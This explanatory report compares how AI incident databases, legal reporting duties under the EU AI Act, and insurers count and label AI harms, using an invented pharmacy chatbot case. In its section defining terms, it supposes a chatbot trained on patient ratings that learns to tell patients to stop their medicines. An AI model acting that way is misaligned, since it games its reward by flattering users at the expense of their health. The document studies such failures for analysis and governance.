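# Why AI harm classifications disagree across incident databases, law and insurance

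## Three systems that record AI harm, and what each is for

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system plays a part in harm to people, property or the environment. No single authority keeps a list of these events. Editors enter some in public incident databases, companies report some to regulators, injured people take some to court, and businesses claim for some on their insurance. One event may be recorded in all of these places or in none. When there are several records, they often disagree about how many events there were, what caused them and what kind of harm they did. Much of that disagreement arises because the records serve different purposes.

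### Learning, liability and payment

Incident databases exist so that people can learn from failures. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of reports about AI systems that went wrong, is meant to help researchers and developers avoid repeating bad outcomes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the press. The OECD's *AI Incidents* states a similar purpose, which is to let operators of AI systems and policymakers learn from incidents anywhere in the world. A well-sourced allegation is often enough to learn from, and it is available years before a verdict. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, therefore tell editors to record publicly documented allegations in cautious wording, without ruling on every disputed fact.

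Law assigns duties and compensation. Some statutes, such as the European Union's AI Act, require companies to report certain events to an authority, which can then investigate. Courts decide who must pay for a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) explains that a tort suit lets the victim of a wrong seek a remedy from the person who injured her. A court therefore needs a claimant, a defendant and a ground that the law already recognises. An event that lacks any of these never becomes a case, even if people could learn from it.

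In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) found that few reporting systems in aviation, nuclear power, healthcare and other safety-critical industries in the United States serve both learning and accountability. The two goals tend to call for opposite designs. Their example is a voluntary scheme in which companies report their own failures to a regulator. Companies will not report much if they expect to be fined for it.

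Insurers decide which losses a contract covers. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for liability rules covering AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision), says that insurance settles who pays, while liability law settles who is responsible and why. Insurers also have an interest in learning from incidents, because they must price next year's policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calls loss data (what goes wrong, why, how often and at what cost) the foundation of any insurance market, and recommends collecting data on near misses and lawsuits too. An insurer's pricing staff may therefore want to know about an event that its claims staff would not pay for.

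### The terms, with one invented example

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer patients' questions about their medicines.

*Harm* is an adverse effect on someone or something that matters. It may be physical, psychological or economic, and the OECD's *Name it to tame it* adds that some harms, such as damage to reputation, are hard to quantify. In the pharmacy case, a patient doubles her dose on the chatbot's advice and ends up in hospital. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sorts harm into four categories: injury to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI system's development, use or malfunction may lead to the harm directly or indirectly.

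A *hazard* is a condition or behaviour that could lead to harm but has not done so. For example, the chatbot confuses two tablet strengths of the same drug, but no patient has asked about that drug yet.

A *near miss* is an event that would have caused harm if something outside the system had not intervened. For example, a pharmacist hears the patient repeat the chatbot's advice and stops her from following it. For the AIID, Atherton and McGregor ordinarily exclude cases in which a built-in safeguard prevented the harm, so if the chatbot's own dose checker had blocked the answer, there would usually be no near miss to record. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, whereas the AIID counts them as incidents.

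*Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause or assist harm, such as asking a chatbot how much of a drug would kill a relative. The system may work exactly as its makers designed it.

An *alignment failure* is behaviour in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended, as opposed to misuse by a person or a lack of ability. For example, a chatbot rewarded in training for high patient ratings might learn to tell patients who dislike their pills that they can stop taking them. If it confused two tablet strengths, that would be a lack of ability. Either fault can put a patient in hospital, and a newspaper report of the admission would probably not reveal which one caused it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) reports that public databases hold mostly high-level information, whereas finding a precise cause can require facts such as whether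 the instructions given to human raters during training biased their feedback.

A *cause of action* is a legal ground for suing, made up of elements that the plaintiff must prove. Thomson Reuters' *cause of action overview and how to specify elements* cites an 1873 English ruling, *Coke v. Gill*, which held that a cause of action includes every essential fact the plaintiff must establish to show a right to relief. A patient who sues the pharmacy for negligence must show that it owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty and that the breach injured her.

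A *coverage trigger* is the event or claim that an insurance policy requires before the insurer must respond. If the policy requires a claim, the trigger is the patient's letter demanding compensation, which may reach the pharmacy long after the overdose.

### Four decisions

Whoever keeps the record has to decide whether to include the overdose, where it begins and ends, what to name as its cause and what to call the harm.

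When deciding whether to admit an incident, AIID editors look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system with a causal role, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. The overdose qualifies, and so does the pharmacist's interception if somebody documented it publicly. People can learn as much from a near miss as from an injury, without anyone being hurt. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026), a review of US federal court opinions involving AI, notes that negligence typically requires actual harm, so near misses are unlikely to reach litigation. An insurer handling claims ordinarily has nothing to pay either, because nobody suffered a loss.

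The systems also differ in how they treat intentional harm. The AIID includes misuse, and Perset and Aranda count intentional misuse as part of the "use" of a system. Insurance covers accidents, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that injurers cannot buy cover for their own intentional attacks or misuse. The poisoner in the example could appear in a database and in a criminal court, but could not buy insurance for the poisoning. The pharmacy, which did not intend the harm, might still have cover if the victim's family sued it.

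Whatever their rules for including events, all three systems can record only what somebody has noticed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that AI agents often fail silently, producing plausible but wrong outputs while appearing to run normally.

**Boundaries.** Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong dose to sixty patients in a month. Fifty-eight of them join a class action, in which many people with similar claims sue together, and two sue alone. Incident databases, courts and insurers may count these events differently because each has its own *unit of count*, meaning whatever it treats as one. Editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) would probably open a single record and add the lawsuits to it as later developments, because the lesson is the same for all sixty patients. The courts have three cases, because a judge must resolve each dispute between its own parties. The insurer may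 count sixty claims or one occurrence, depending on the policy. That count can change how much the insurer pays, because deductibles and payment limits often apply to each claim or each occurrence.

Researchers who combine databases also have to decide what counts as one incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) counts a single harmful event or continuous episode as one incident. When it is unclear whether two records describe the same incident, it keeps them separate, because a wrong merge would remove an incident from the count while a missed merge would leave a duplicate. This is a sensible way to avoid losing incidents, but it can inflate the total. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count incidents as an unsolved problem, including whether a recurring failure is one incident or many and how to count harm that a single model spreads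 across many people or deployments.

The AIID considers an AI system implicated in a harm if the harm would probably not have occurred in much the same way without it. The system need not be the only or main cause. This low threshold suits a collection meant for learning, and Atherton and McGregor caution researchers that an incident's title is not a finding of legal liability or technical causation. They also suggest three lenses for editors: misuse, failure and security. None is specific to alignment, so the chatbot that flatters its patients and the one that mixes up tablet strengths would both count as failures.

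A judge in the negligence suit has the narrower task of deciding whether this defendant's breach injured this claimant. The judge may not need to look for any cause beyond the pharmacy's failure to test the chatbot. Often the court does not reach the question of causation. Yu and Hutson describe disputes that may be decided on jurisdiction, the claimant's standing to sue or an arbitration clause before anyone examines what the AI system did.

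An insurer uses the description of the cause to help decide which policy applies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to describe one AI loss: as a model's output, a hostile prompt, a compromised tool, a vendor's failure, or a person's decision to rely on the system. Each points to a different line of insurance. The overdose might be a professional error by the pharmacy or a defect in a product it bought. When a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, insurers call the result silent AI exposure. The parties may then have to argue over whether AI caused the loss, served as a tool, was the product that failed, or was merely part of the background.

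**The name of the harm.** Under the OECD's categories, the overdose is an injury to health. In court it may be negligence, and perhaps also a breach of consumer protection law if the pharmacy advertised the chatbot as reliable. To an insurer it is bodily injury, which a policy written only for financial losses may not cover. Yu and Hutson attribute the mismatch between databases and courts to how each organises its categories. People who build incident taxonomies (fixed sets of categories for labelling incidents) organise them around the harm experienced and the technology, while legal categories follow causes of action. One incident of humiliating sexual imagery can therefore fall under several legal headings. Large-scale disinformation and surveillance have a category of their own among incidents, but had no clear counterpart in the court disputes that Yu and Hutson reviewed.

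### Different questions and plain errors

A useful test for any disagreement between two records is whether it would remain if both record-keepers had the same facts and applied the same rule correctly. The AIID's one incident and the courts' three cases do not conflict, because editors and judges were counting different things. But suppose a second newspaper covers the overdoses without naming the pharmacy, and an AIID editor mistakes the story for a new event and opens a second record. The second record is an error under the database's own rule, and an editor who notices it can correct it.

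The test does not settle every case. Sidhu and colleagues point out that taxonomy categories overlap, so reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Low coder agreement, meaning that people or models labelling the same incident independently often choose different labels, may therefore reflect carelessness, vague categories or a report with too little detail. Classifications that answer different questions can also cause problems. Sidhu and colleagues accept having several taxonomies, because a database can hold them all and use each for its own purpose. They are more concerned about conflicting legal definitions, because these determine obligations, and a company may have to report an event in one jurisdiction but not in another.

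Anyone who adds up the records needs to know which kind of disagreement is present, because the remedies differ. In the pharmacy example, if the insurer counts claims, one incident, three lawsuits and sixty claims make sixty-four records. Sixty people were hurt and nobody has made a mistake, so checking the records will not make the total meaningful. Averaging does not help either. Independent errors tend to cancel when several people measure the same quantity, but incidents, lawsuits and claims are different quantities. The duplicate AIID record is a simpler problem that can be fixed by removing it.

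The opposite mistake is to treat an event's absence from one system as a correction of another. If the pharmacist's interception appears in a database but not in any court file, that absence is not evidence that the database is wrong.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, defines its unit of count and makes no claims about prevalence. Estimating the total number of harms takes more than counting entries, even within a single database. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found that one AIID entry may contain a single instance of harm and another may contain hundreds, so they estimate a range of harms for each entry before adding them up.

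## How public incident databases admit, bound and label events

Public incident databases would handle a local newspaper's report of the pharmacy overdose differently. At the AIID, human editors would read the article and decide whether to include it. At the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), language models do most of the sorting. The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) uses yet another definition of an incident.

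### How an article becomes an AIID incident

An editor first stores the article as a report. Atherton and McGregor, in the current edition of their guide (October 2026), treat a report as evidence. The incident is a separate record, a neutral summary of about 500 characters to which editors can attach any number of reports. So the editor searches for an existing record of the overdose, using the names of the pharmacy, the chatbot and the town.

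If the event described in an article is not yet in the database, the editor checks the article against five admission criteria. The article must describe a specific event, so a column that only warns that medical chatbots are dangerous does not qualify. The AI system must be identifiable, though its exact model may be unknown, and it must have contributed to the harm or near harm. The harm or near harm must go beyond ordinary inconvenience. At least one source must support the essential facts, so that the editor can describe any remaining doubt without guessing.

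The causation question, a but-for test of whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI, leaves the most room for argument. Atherton and McGregor exclude a case in which a company's AI programme exposed employees' data because of ordinary access controls. AI was the programme's purpose but played no part in the leak. Other cases have no clear answer. For example, the patient might have misread the label on her pills anyway. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) concede in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that nobody may ever be able to settle such a counterfactual, but editors need only judge what is probable.

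The bar for harm is low. A corrected court filing or an unjustified account suspension can qualify. So can a voice-cloning scam in which a bank employee stops the victim's transfer, if someone documented the events. A wrong answer that no one relied on usually does not.

Atherton and McGregor also list kinds of story that editors should presume to be out of scope:

- forecasts, thought experiments and general criticism of a product
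- benchmark failures and errors that stay inside testing or private drafting
- demonstrations that an attack is possible, when nobody has exploited it
- routine downtime and degraded service
- stories in which AI is only a label, a funding goal or the business of the company involved
- aggregate claims that editors cannot resolve into identifiable events

Under these rules, the same fault may or may not count as an incident, depending on where it surfaced. An invented citation is a product error if a lawyer catches it in a draft, but it becomes an incident once the lawyer files it with a court. Similarly, the AIID would have no incident if the pharmacy's own testers had found that the chatbot confused two tablet strengths. An outage that draws thousands of complaints is not an incident unless it also causes harm, for example by interrupting emergency care. Editors may depart from the presumptions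 when a source documents a concrete event that passes the tests for causation and harm.

The AIID records some of the reports it rejects as incidents under the heading "issue", its term for roughly what the OECD calls a hazard. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the category after a backlog of such reports had built up in the review queue. One of the paper's examples is a report that slight changes to street signs could fool machine-learning systems, which was classed as an issue because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

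### Where one AIID incident ends

If the patient sues a year later, the editor adds the lawsuit to the existing record, as they would a regulator's notice, a recall or an apology. The incident keeps the date of the overdose. Editors use the date of a lawsuit only when they cannot establish when the harm began, so a class action filed in 2026 over decisions that started in 2023 belongs under 2023. Anyone who compares the AIID with court dockets year by year will therefore find the same harm under different years, even though both dates are correct.

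Suppose a patient in another town gets the same wrong dose from the same chatbot. If the press treats both overdoses as one episode, they can share a record. If the second is a distinct event, it may be a *variant*, which must involve the same system and substantially similar causes and harms. When editors do not know the system in one of the cases, Atherton and McGregor recommend linking the two as related incidents. Editors may also open a full new record when combining the events would hide differences in place, actors or official response. Variants exist because some systems cause the same kind of incident many times. Paeth and colleagues point out that a chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands of people even if it rarely makes things up.

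Editors can treat campaigns more flexibly. A coordinated disinformation operation can be one incident if the same people used the same tools on the same targets for the same purpose. A single deepfake within it may also have its own record, linked to the campaign's, if its date, victim or consequences are useful to look up separately. The separate record makes the deepfake easier to find, but anyone adding up the records counts part of the campaign twice. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to create a record for every post or image.

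Some harms have no clear boundaries. Paeth and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use. It is also unclear when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The AIID has one record for the whole affair, though each family's experience could arguably be a separate incident.

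Harm to society at large is even harder to classify. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues reported that the AIID does index such cases, including one in which YouTube recommended election-fraud content disproportionately to people who already doubted the election, though it was unclear whether any individual viewer had been directly harmed. Under the 2026 guide, editors should treat a source as an issue if it reports a statistical disparity but no identifiable events. Read strictly, that rule might exclude the YouTube record today, so older and newer entries may have been admitted under slightly different rules.

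### How an article becomes an AIM incident

AIM starts from the OECD's definition of an incident, which has four categories of harm. The definition covers a single event, a circumstance or a series of events. AIM also includes hazards that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) describes the procedure in use since November 2024. A commercial news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". AIM takes the events that carry AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to harm. A larger model, GPT-4o, then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

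Next, the models classify each article in the event separately, this time from its text. If the labels differ, the event takes the most common one. Suppose the overdose produces three articles, one describing the patient's admission to hospital and two discussing the dangers of medical chatbots. If the models label the two commentaries as hazards, the event becomes a hazard, even though a patient is in hospital. In the OECD's own example, two hazard labels out of three likewise override an initial finding that the event was an incident.

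Voting keeps a single misread article from deciding the label. But the articles are not independent, since several outlets may run the same agency story or follow each other's angle. The vote therefore reflects how the press framed the event as much as what happened. An AIID editor in the same position would need only the one article about the hospital.

AIM also uses software to decide what counts as the same event. For each new event, the system finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model, o3-mini, decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. Articles can join an event for four days after it first appears. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event by mistake. The patient's lawsuit, filed a year later, could become a second AIM entry unless the model matches it to the first. In the AIID, it would be another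 report on the same incident.

The two collections also handle corrections differently. AIID editors can reclassify or remove a record if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved. AIM writes its summary and other details when it adds the event, using three articles chosen partly by the rank of their outlets. The OECD does not independently verify what the articles say. It plans to add court rulings, decisions by supervisory authorities and direct submissions made through its common reporting framework. Before November 2024, AIM used older machine-learning techniques, and the OECD is still relabelling the data from that period, so studies of the earlier data describe a somewhat different system.

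### What AIAAIC counts

AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that comes to public notice as "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" and that has caused or might cause harm. Sidhu and colleagues present this definition alongside those of AIM and the AIID. Under AIAAIC's definition, a potential harm can count as an incident, whereas AIM would record it as a hazard and the AIID would require a near miss. The word "sudden" seems to exclude slow harms, such as years of biased decisions, although the repository's name also includes "controversies".

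Its entries range widely. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) objects to three of them: smog from gas turbines at a data centre of the AI company xAI, industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre, and a lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Microsoft of infringing copyright in training their models. The first two would probably also fail the AIID's but-for test, because turbines and building sites pollute regardless of what the computers run. The objection to the lawsuit is weaker, because the OECD's definition covers the development of AI systems and breaches of intellectual property law. The lawsuit therefore arguably describes an incident if its allegations are true.

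### Four ways to label the same overdose

The main schemes for labeling events in incident databases differ in whether they describe the harm or its cause.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, built a classification scheme around harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires four elements: an entity, a harm or potential harm that it experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. *Tangible* harm is material, so a third party can observe and verify it, as with a broken arm or lost income. *Intangible* harm, such as psychological distress or loss of trust, usually cannot be observed directly.

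The scheme also separates harm that happened from harm that could have happened. In one of Hoffmann and Frase's examples, a self-driving car fails to recognise a red light. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is a harm issue that is not imminent. CSET's coders make these distinctions only for tangible harm, because news reports rarely contain enough detail to tell whether an intangible harm occurred or only could have.

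Coders can conclude that an incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID) was not an AI harm. The AIID includes a driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017, but Hoffmann and Frase reject it because staff caused the crash by failing to apply the brakes after maintenance. They also reject a formula for kidney function that harmed Black patients by underestimating their risk, because they do not count a fixed equation as AI. Such differences change the totals. The AIID's *CSETv1 Charts* show 82 labelled incidents in the information and communication sector, of which 59 meet CSET's definition of AI harm.

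The **Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF)** scheme classifies incidents by their technical causes. Coders record the system's goal (such as face recognition), the technology it used, and the technical fault that produced the bad result. They mark each label as "known" or "potential" and keep the passage that supports it, because press reports seldom reveal how a system works. The scheme fits some incidents badly. For example, a deepfake generator may work exactly as designed, which leaves no technical failure to record.

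The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) catalogues published descriptions of AI risks, and researchers later applied its two taxonomies to incidents. In the causal taxonomy, a coder chooses the entity behind the harm (AI, human or other), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, divided into 24 subdomains. One subdomain covers environmental harm, including data centres' energy use, so coders can classify events that AIID editors would ordinarily reject.

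The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify AIID reports under the MIT taxonomies and rate their severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* sets a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each of ten types of harm, which the initiative adapted from CSET's work. A 4 for privacy is not meant to be equivalent to a 4 for physical harm. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that one call to the model summarises and classifies the incident, and a second rates severity from a bare list of the harms, because commentary in the original articles had been skewing the results.

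The overdose might receive these labels:

| Scheme | What the coder decides | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | What harm occurred, and did it happen? | Tangible harm event: physical health |
| GMF | What was the system for, how did it work, what failed? | Answering questions about medicines (known); language model (potential); cause of the wrong answer (potential) |
| MIT causal | Who or what caused it, on purpose or not, and when? | AI; unintentional; after deployment |
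| MIT domain | What kind of risk is it? | False or misleading information, lack of capability, or overreliance |
| MIT severity | How bad was each type of harm? | Mid-range for physical harm; low for financial loss |

Most rows are compatible because they answer different questions. The domain row is harder to code because three subdomains match the incident and the coder has to pick one. The chatbot gave false information, it did so because it was unreliable, and the patient trusted it with a medical decision. A fourth subdomain, for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, would fit best if the chatbot had learned to please patients at the expense of their health, but a coder working from press reports could seldom tell whether it had.

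### How often coders agree

At CSET, two annotators classify each incident independently, colleagues review the result, and staff check a random selection before publication. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators' cultural and personal experiences differ. They give no agreement score. Hoffmann and Frase add that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one of their incidents, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the match. People might disagree about whether this was an inconvenience or emotional distress to the referee or the fans.

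Researchers who have quantified agreement between coders have mostly used two measures. One, the *Jaccard index*, suits schemes that let coders apply several labels at once. It is the number of labels two coders share, divided by the number of different labels they used between them. If one coder tags the overdose "health", "finance" and "chatbot", and another tags it "health", "chatbot" and "privacy", they share two labels out of four, and the index is 0.5. A score of 1 means the two coders chose identical sets.

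In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested a taxonomy of AI security incidents, in which someone compromises an AI system. Three of them labelled five incidents, and their agreement scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71. They disagreed most in the fields about harm, where two of the three coders had much less background than the third. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders on incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) was only about 0.55. The human scores are probably higher than ordinary users would achieve, because the coders had helped to write the taxonomy and had already revised it after a trial on 16 incidents.

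*Cohen's kappa* is for cases where each coder picks a single label, and it allows for lucky agreement. If *p* is the share of cases on which two coders agree and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Raw agreement overstates how well coders agree because some matches happen by chance. Kappa corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), a human coder and a set of language models judged whether 100 incidents involved overreliance on AI, and they agreed on 78. Each had answered "yes" 37 times, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 53 (0.37 × 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.63 = 0.53). Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.53.

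Mengesha and colleagues compared how people and a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled incidents on two topics. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, the average agreement (kappa) was 0.56 between pairs of people and 0.69 between the model and a person. For chatbots, the figures were 0.68 and 0.81. They call this a sanity check, since each average rests on no more than six pairs, and one perfect score may have arisen because a rater had seen the model's labels. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classified how organisations responded to incidents, also found that a model agreed with each of two annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. This makes the model a reasonable stand-in for a typical coder, but its labels can still be wrong, because a model and a person can misread an article with little detail in the same way.

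### Testing the MIT classifier

The MIT tracker matters more than most labelling projects because it covers nearly the whole AIID. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives its coverage as about 1,600 incidents. In 2025 Mylius estimated from early, informal spot checks that about 20 per cent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's on a five-point scale.

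The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently labelled ten AIID incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. Eight language models labelled the same incidents. For ratings with a natural order, the researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements (1 against 4) far more than small ones (2 against 3).

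The two reviewers' agreement score on severity was 0.31 across 100 ratings, conventionally called "fair". Their score on the risk level under the EU's AI Act was 0.56, or "moderate", from only ten ratings. Without any adjustment, several models matched or beat the human level, meaning the agreement between the reviewers, on severity, the MIT domains and the causal taxonomy. The eight models did badly on the AI Act, where four of them agreed with the reviewers less than chance would predict. After the researchers clarified the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human level on all five tasks.

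The MIT AI Risk Initiative concludes that automatic classification is a workable way to scale up. That seems fair for broad categories, but matching the human reviewers on severity is weak evidence of accuracy because the reviewers agreed so little. The comparison also favours the models slightly, because the researchers scored them against labels that two people had discussed, but scored each reviewer against the other's unaided first attempt. They also tested the improved instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to write them. The initiative plans a larger study and intends to hold back some incidents for checking. Until then, charts of severity over time deserve less trust than charts of broad domains.

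### Looking for harm to workers

Researchers who want to find every incident of one kind depend on someone having labelled each one. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched AIM and the AIID for harms to workers, using data from August 2024.

Ledford used AIM's built-in filter to select incidents in the United States since January 2023 for which the database listed workers as affected stakeholders, and got 600. The AIID had no such filter, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents and searched their reports for words such as "hiring", "scheduling" and "workplace", which produced 126 incidents. After reading the reports, Ledford kept 57 in which AI had already contributed to harm or risk for people at work. Some keywords were much more precise than others. All six incidents found with "scheduling" were relevant, compared with 11 of the 33 found with "compensation".

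AIM's 600 worker incidents and the 57 from AIID were counted under different rules, so they do not show a tenfold difference in harm to workers. AIM's software had marked 35 per cent of its worker incidents as future threats, and removing them leaves about 390. Ledford excluded such threats from the AIID set when they were purely speculative. AIM also counted any incident in which its software identified workers as having a stake, whereas Ledford left out deepfakes unrelated to employment, biased image searches for "CEO", and leadership disputes at AI companies. The periods and countries differed too. A single coder applying one rule to both databases might still find more in AIM, but this study does not show how many more. Ledford does establish that neither database made labour harms easy to find, and that a policymaker could form a very different impression depending on which one they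 searched.

### Why the AIID keeps several taxonomies

The AIID's founders expected reasonable people to disagree over labels. According to Sidhu and colleagues, that is why the database makes none of its taxonomies official. Hoffmann and Frase similarly let each organisation define AI and add its own categories of harm, as long as it documents its choices so that others can compare the results.

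There is a good case for having both CSET and GMF, because an official who wants to know how many people AI has injured needs different labels from an engineer who wants to know which methods fail. But hand labelling has been too slow to give either of them much data. In 2024, the AIID had more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels.

The defence is weaker when two people apply the same taxonomy and reach different answers. Some of these disagreements are also reasonable, as with the football camera, but others arise because the form allows only one choice. The MIT researchers suggest scoring how relevant every domain is to an incident instead of picking one. The overdose could then score high for misinformation, unreliability and overreliance, and two coders who now appear to disagree might give similar scores.

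## What the law requires companies to report

Reporting laws oblige the company responsible for an AI system to tell an authority about an incident, usually within days and often in confidence, whereas database editors depend on what journalists and victims make public. The US road safety regulator has required reports of crashes involving automated driving since 2021, but such duties are new for general-purpose AI. Wei and Heim found that only China and the European Union had adopted them by July 2025. California did so that September, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

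A *reportable incident* is an event that a statute requires a company to report. An AIID editor would readily accept the pharmacy overdose into the database, but the company might not have to report it under any of these rules.

### The EU's "serious incident"

Under Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, an AI incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four harms. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets them out:

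- someone's death or serious damage to their health
- disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

These are close to the OECD's four categories of harm, with a higher threshold for most of them.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act places the duty to report on providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. If the pharmacy commissioned the chatbot and put its own brand on it, the pharmacy is the provider. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit assessment and border control, and those built into certain regulated products such as medical devices. A chatbot that answers general questions about medicines probably belongs to neither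 group. If so, its provider would not have to report the overdose under Article 73, even if the patient died.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has drafted guidance on the definition. According to the law firm Hunton, a malfunction could be a misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy, downtime or unexpected behaviour. The list is broad, but the malfunction must still lead to one of the four harms.

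The link between an AI system's output and the harm can be indirect. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes two of the draft's examples, a faulty medical analysis and a refused loan. In cases like these, a doctor or a bank employee may make the final decision, so an event can still meet the definition when a human decision comes between the output and the harm. The provider must report once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", so it does not need proof.

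It is harder to tell which breaches of fundamental rights companies must report. The Act's wording covers any breach of the relevant obligations, so an employer's system that unlawfully rejected one applicant because of her ethnicity might qualify. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), the draft would limit reporting to significant infringements on a large scale. That would spare authorities many individual complaints, but it adds a threshold that is not in the Act, which the Commission's guidance cannot amend.

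Providers must report an incident immediately after they establish a link between the AI system and the incident, or the likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after they become aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. Infrastructure disruptions presumably have a shorter deadline than deaths because a failing power grid can go on harming people until it is fixed.

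A provider that lacks some of the facts may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An investigator could therefore learn which fault in the chatbot caused the overdose.

Article 73 also has exceptions for sectors with their own reporting rules. If the pharmacy's chatbot calculated doses for individual patients, it might count as a medical device. Under the AI Act, the provider would then report only breaches of fundamental rights, and it would report the overdose through the system for medical devices. A count of AI Act reports would therefore miss most of the injuries that medical AI causes to patients.

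### What applies in December 2026

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force on 27 July and postponed much of the high-risk regime. The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products.

The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which classify systems as high-risk and set the main obligations for them. Article 73, which contains the reporting duty, is in another chapter and was not postponed. On a plain reading, the duty has applied since August 2026 but covers almost no systems, because the rules that make a system high-risk are not yet in effect.

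Even after the new dates, the Omnibus exempts high-risk systems already on the market from the reporting duty unless their designs change significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore use a 2026 hiring system for years without its provider having to report anything. Some reports will go to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, instead of national authorities. These include reports from most providers that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model.

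The guidance is also unfinished. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) appeared only on 26 September, with a consultation open until 7 November. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which runs at least to May 2026, lists the final version as unpublished, and none seems to have appeared since. The definitions of "malfunction" and indirect harm described above are therefore still proposals.

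### The separate duty for the largest models

Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents under Article 55 of the EU AI Act. The article applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. It also said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

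The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets reporting deadlines, which Article 55 does not specify: two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. National Law Review notes that the Omnibus did not change the timetable for the duties on the largest models. Enforcement of those duties began on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

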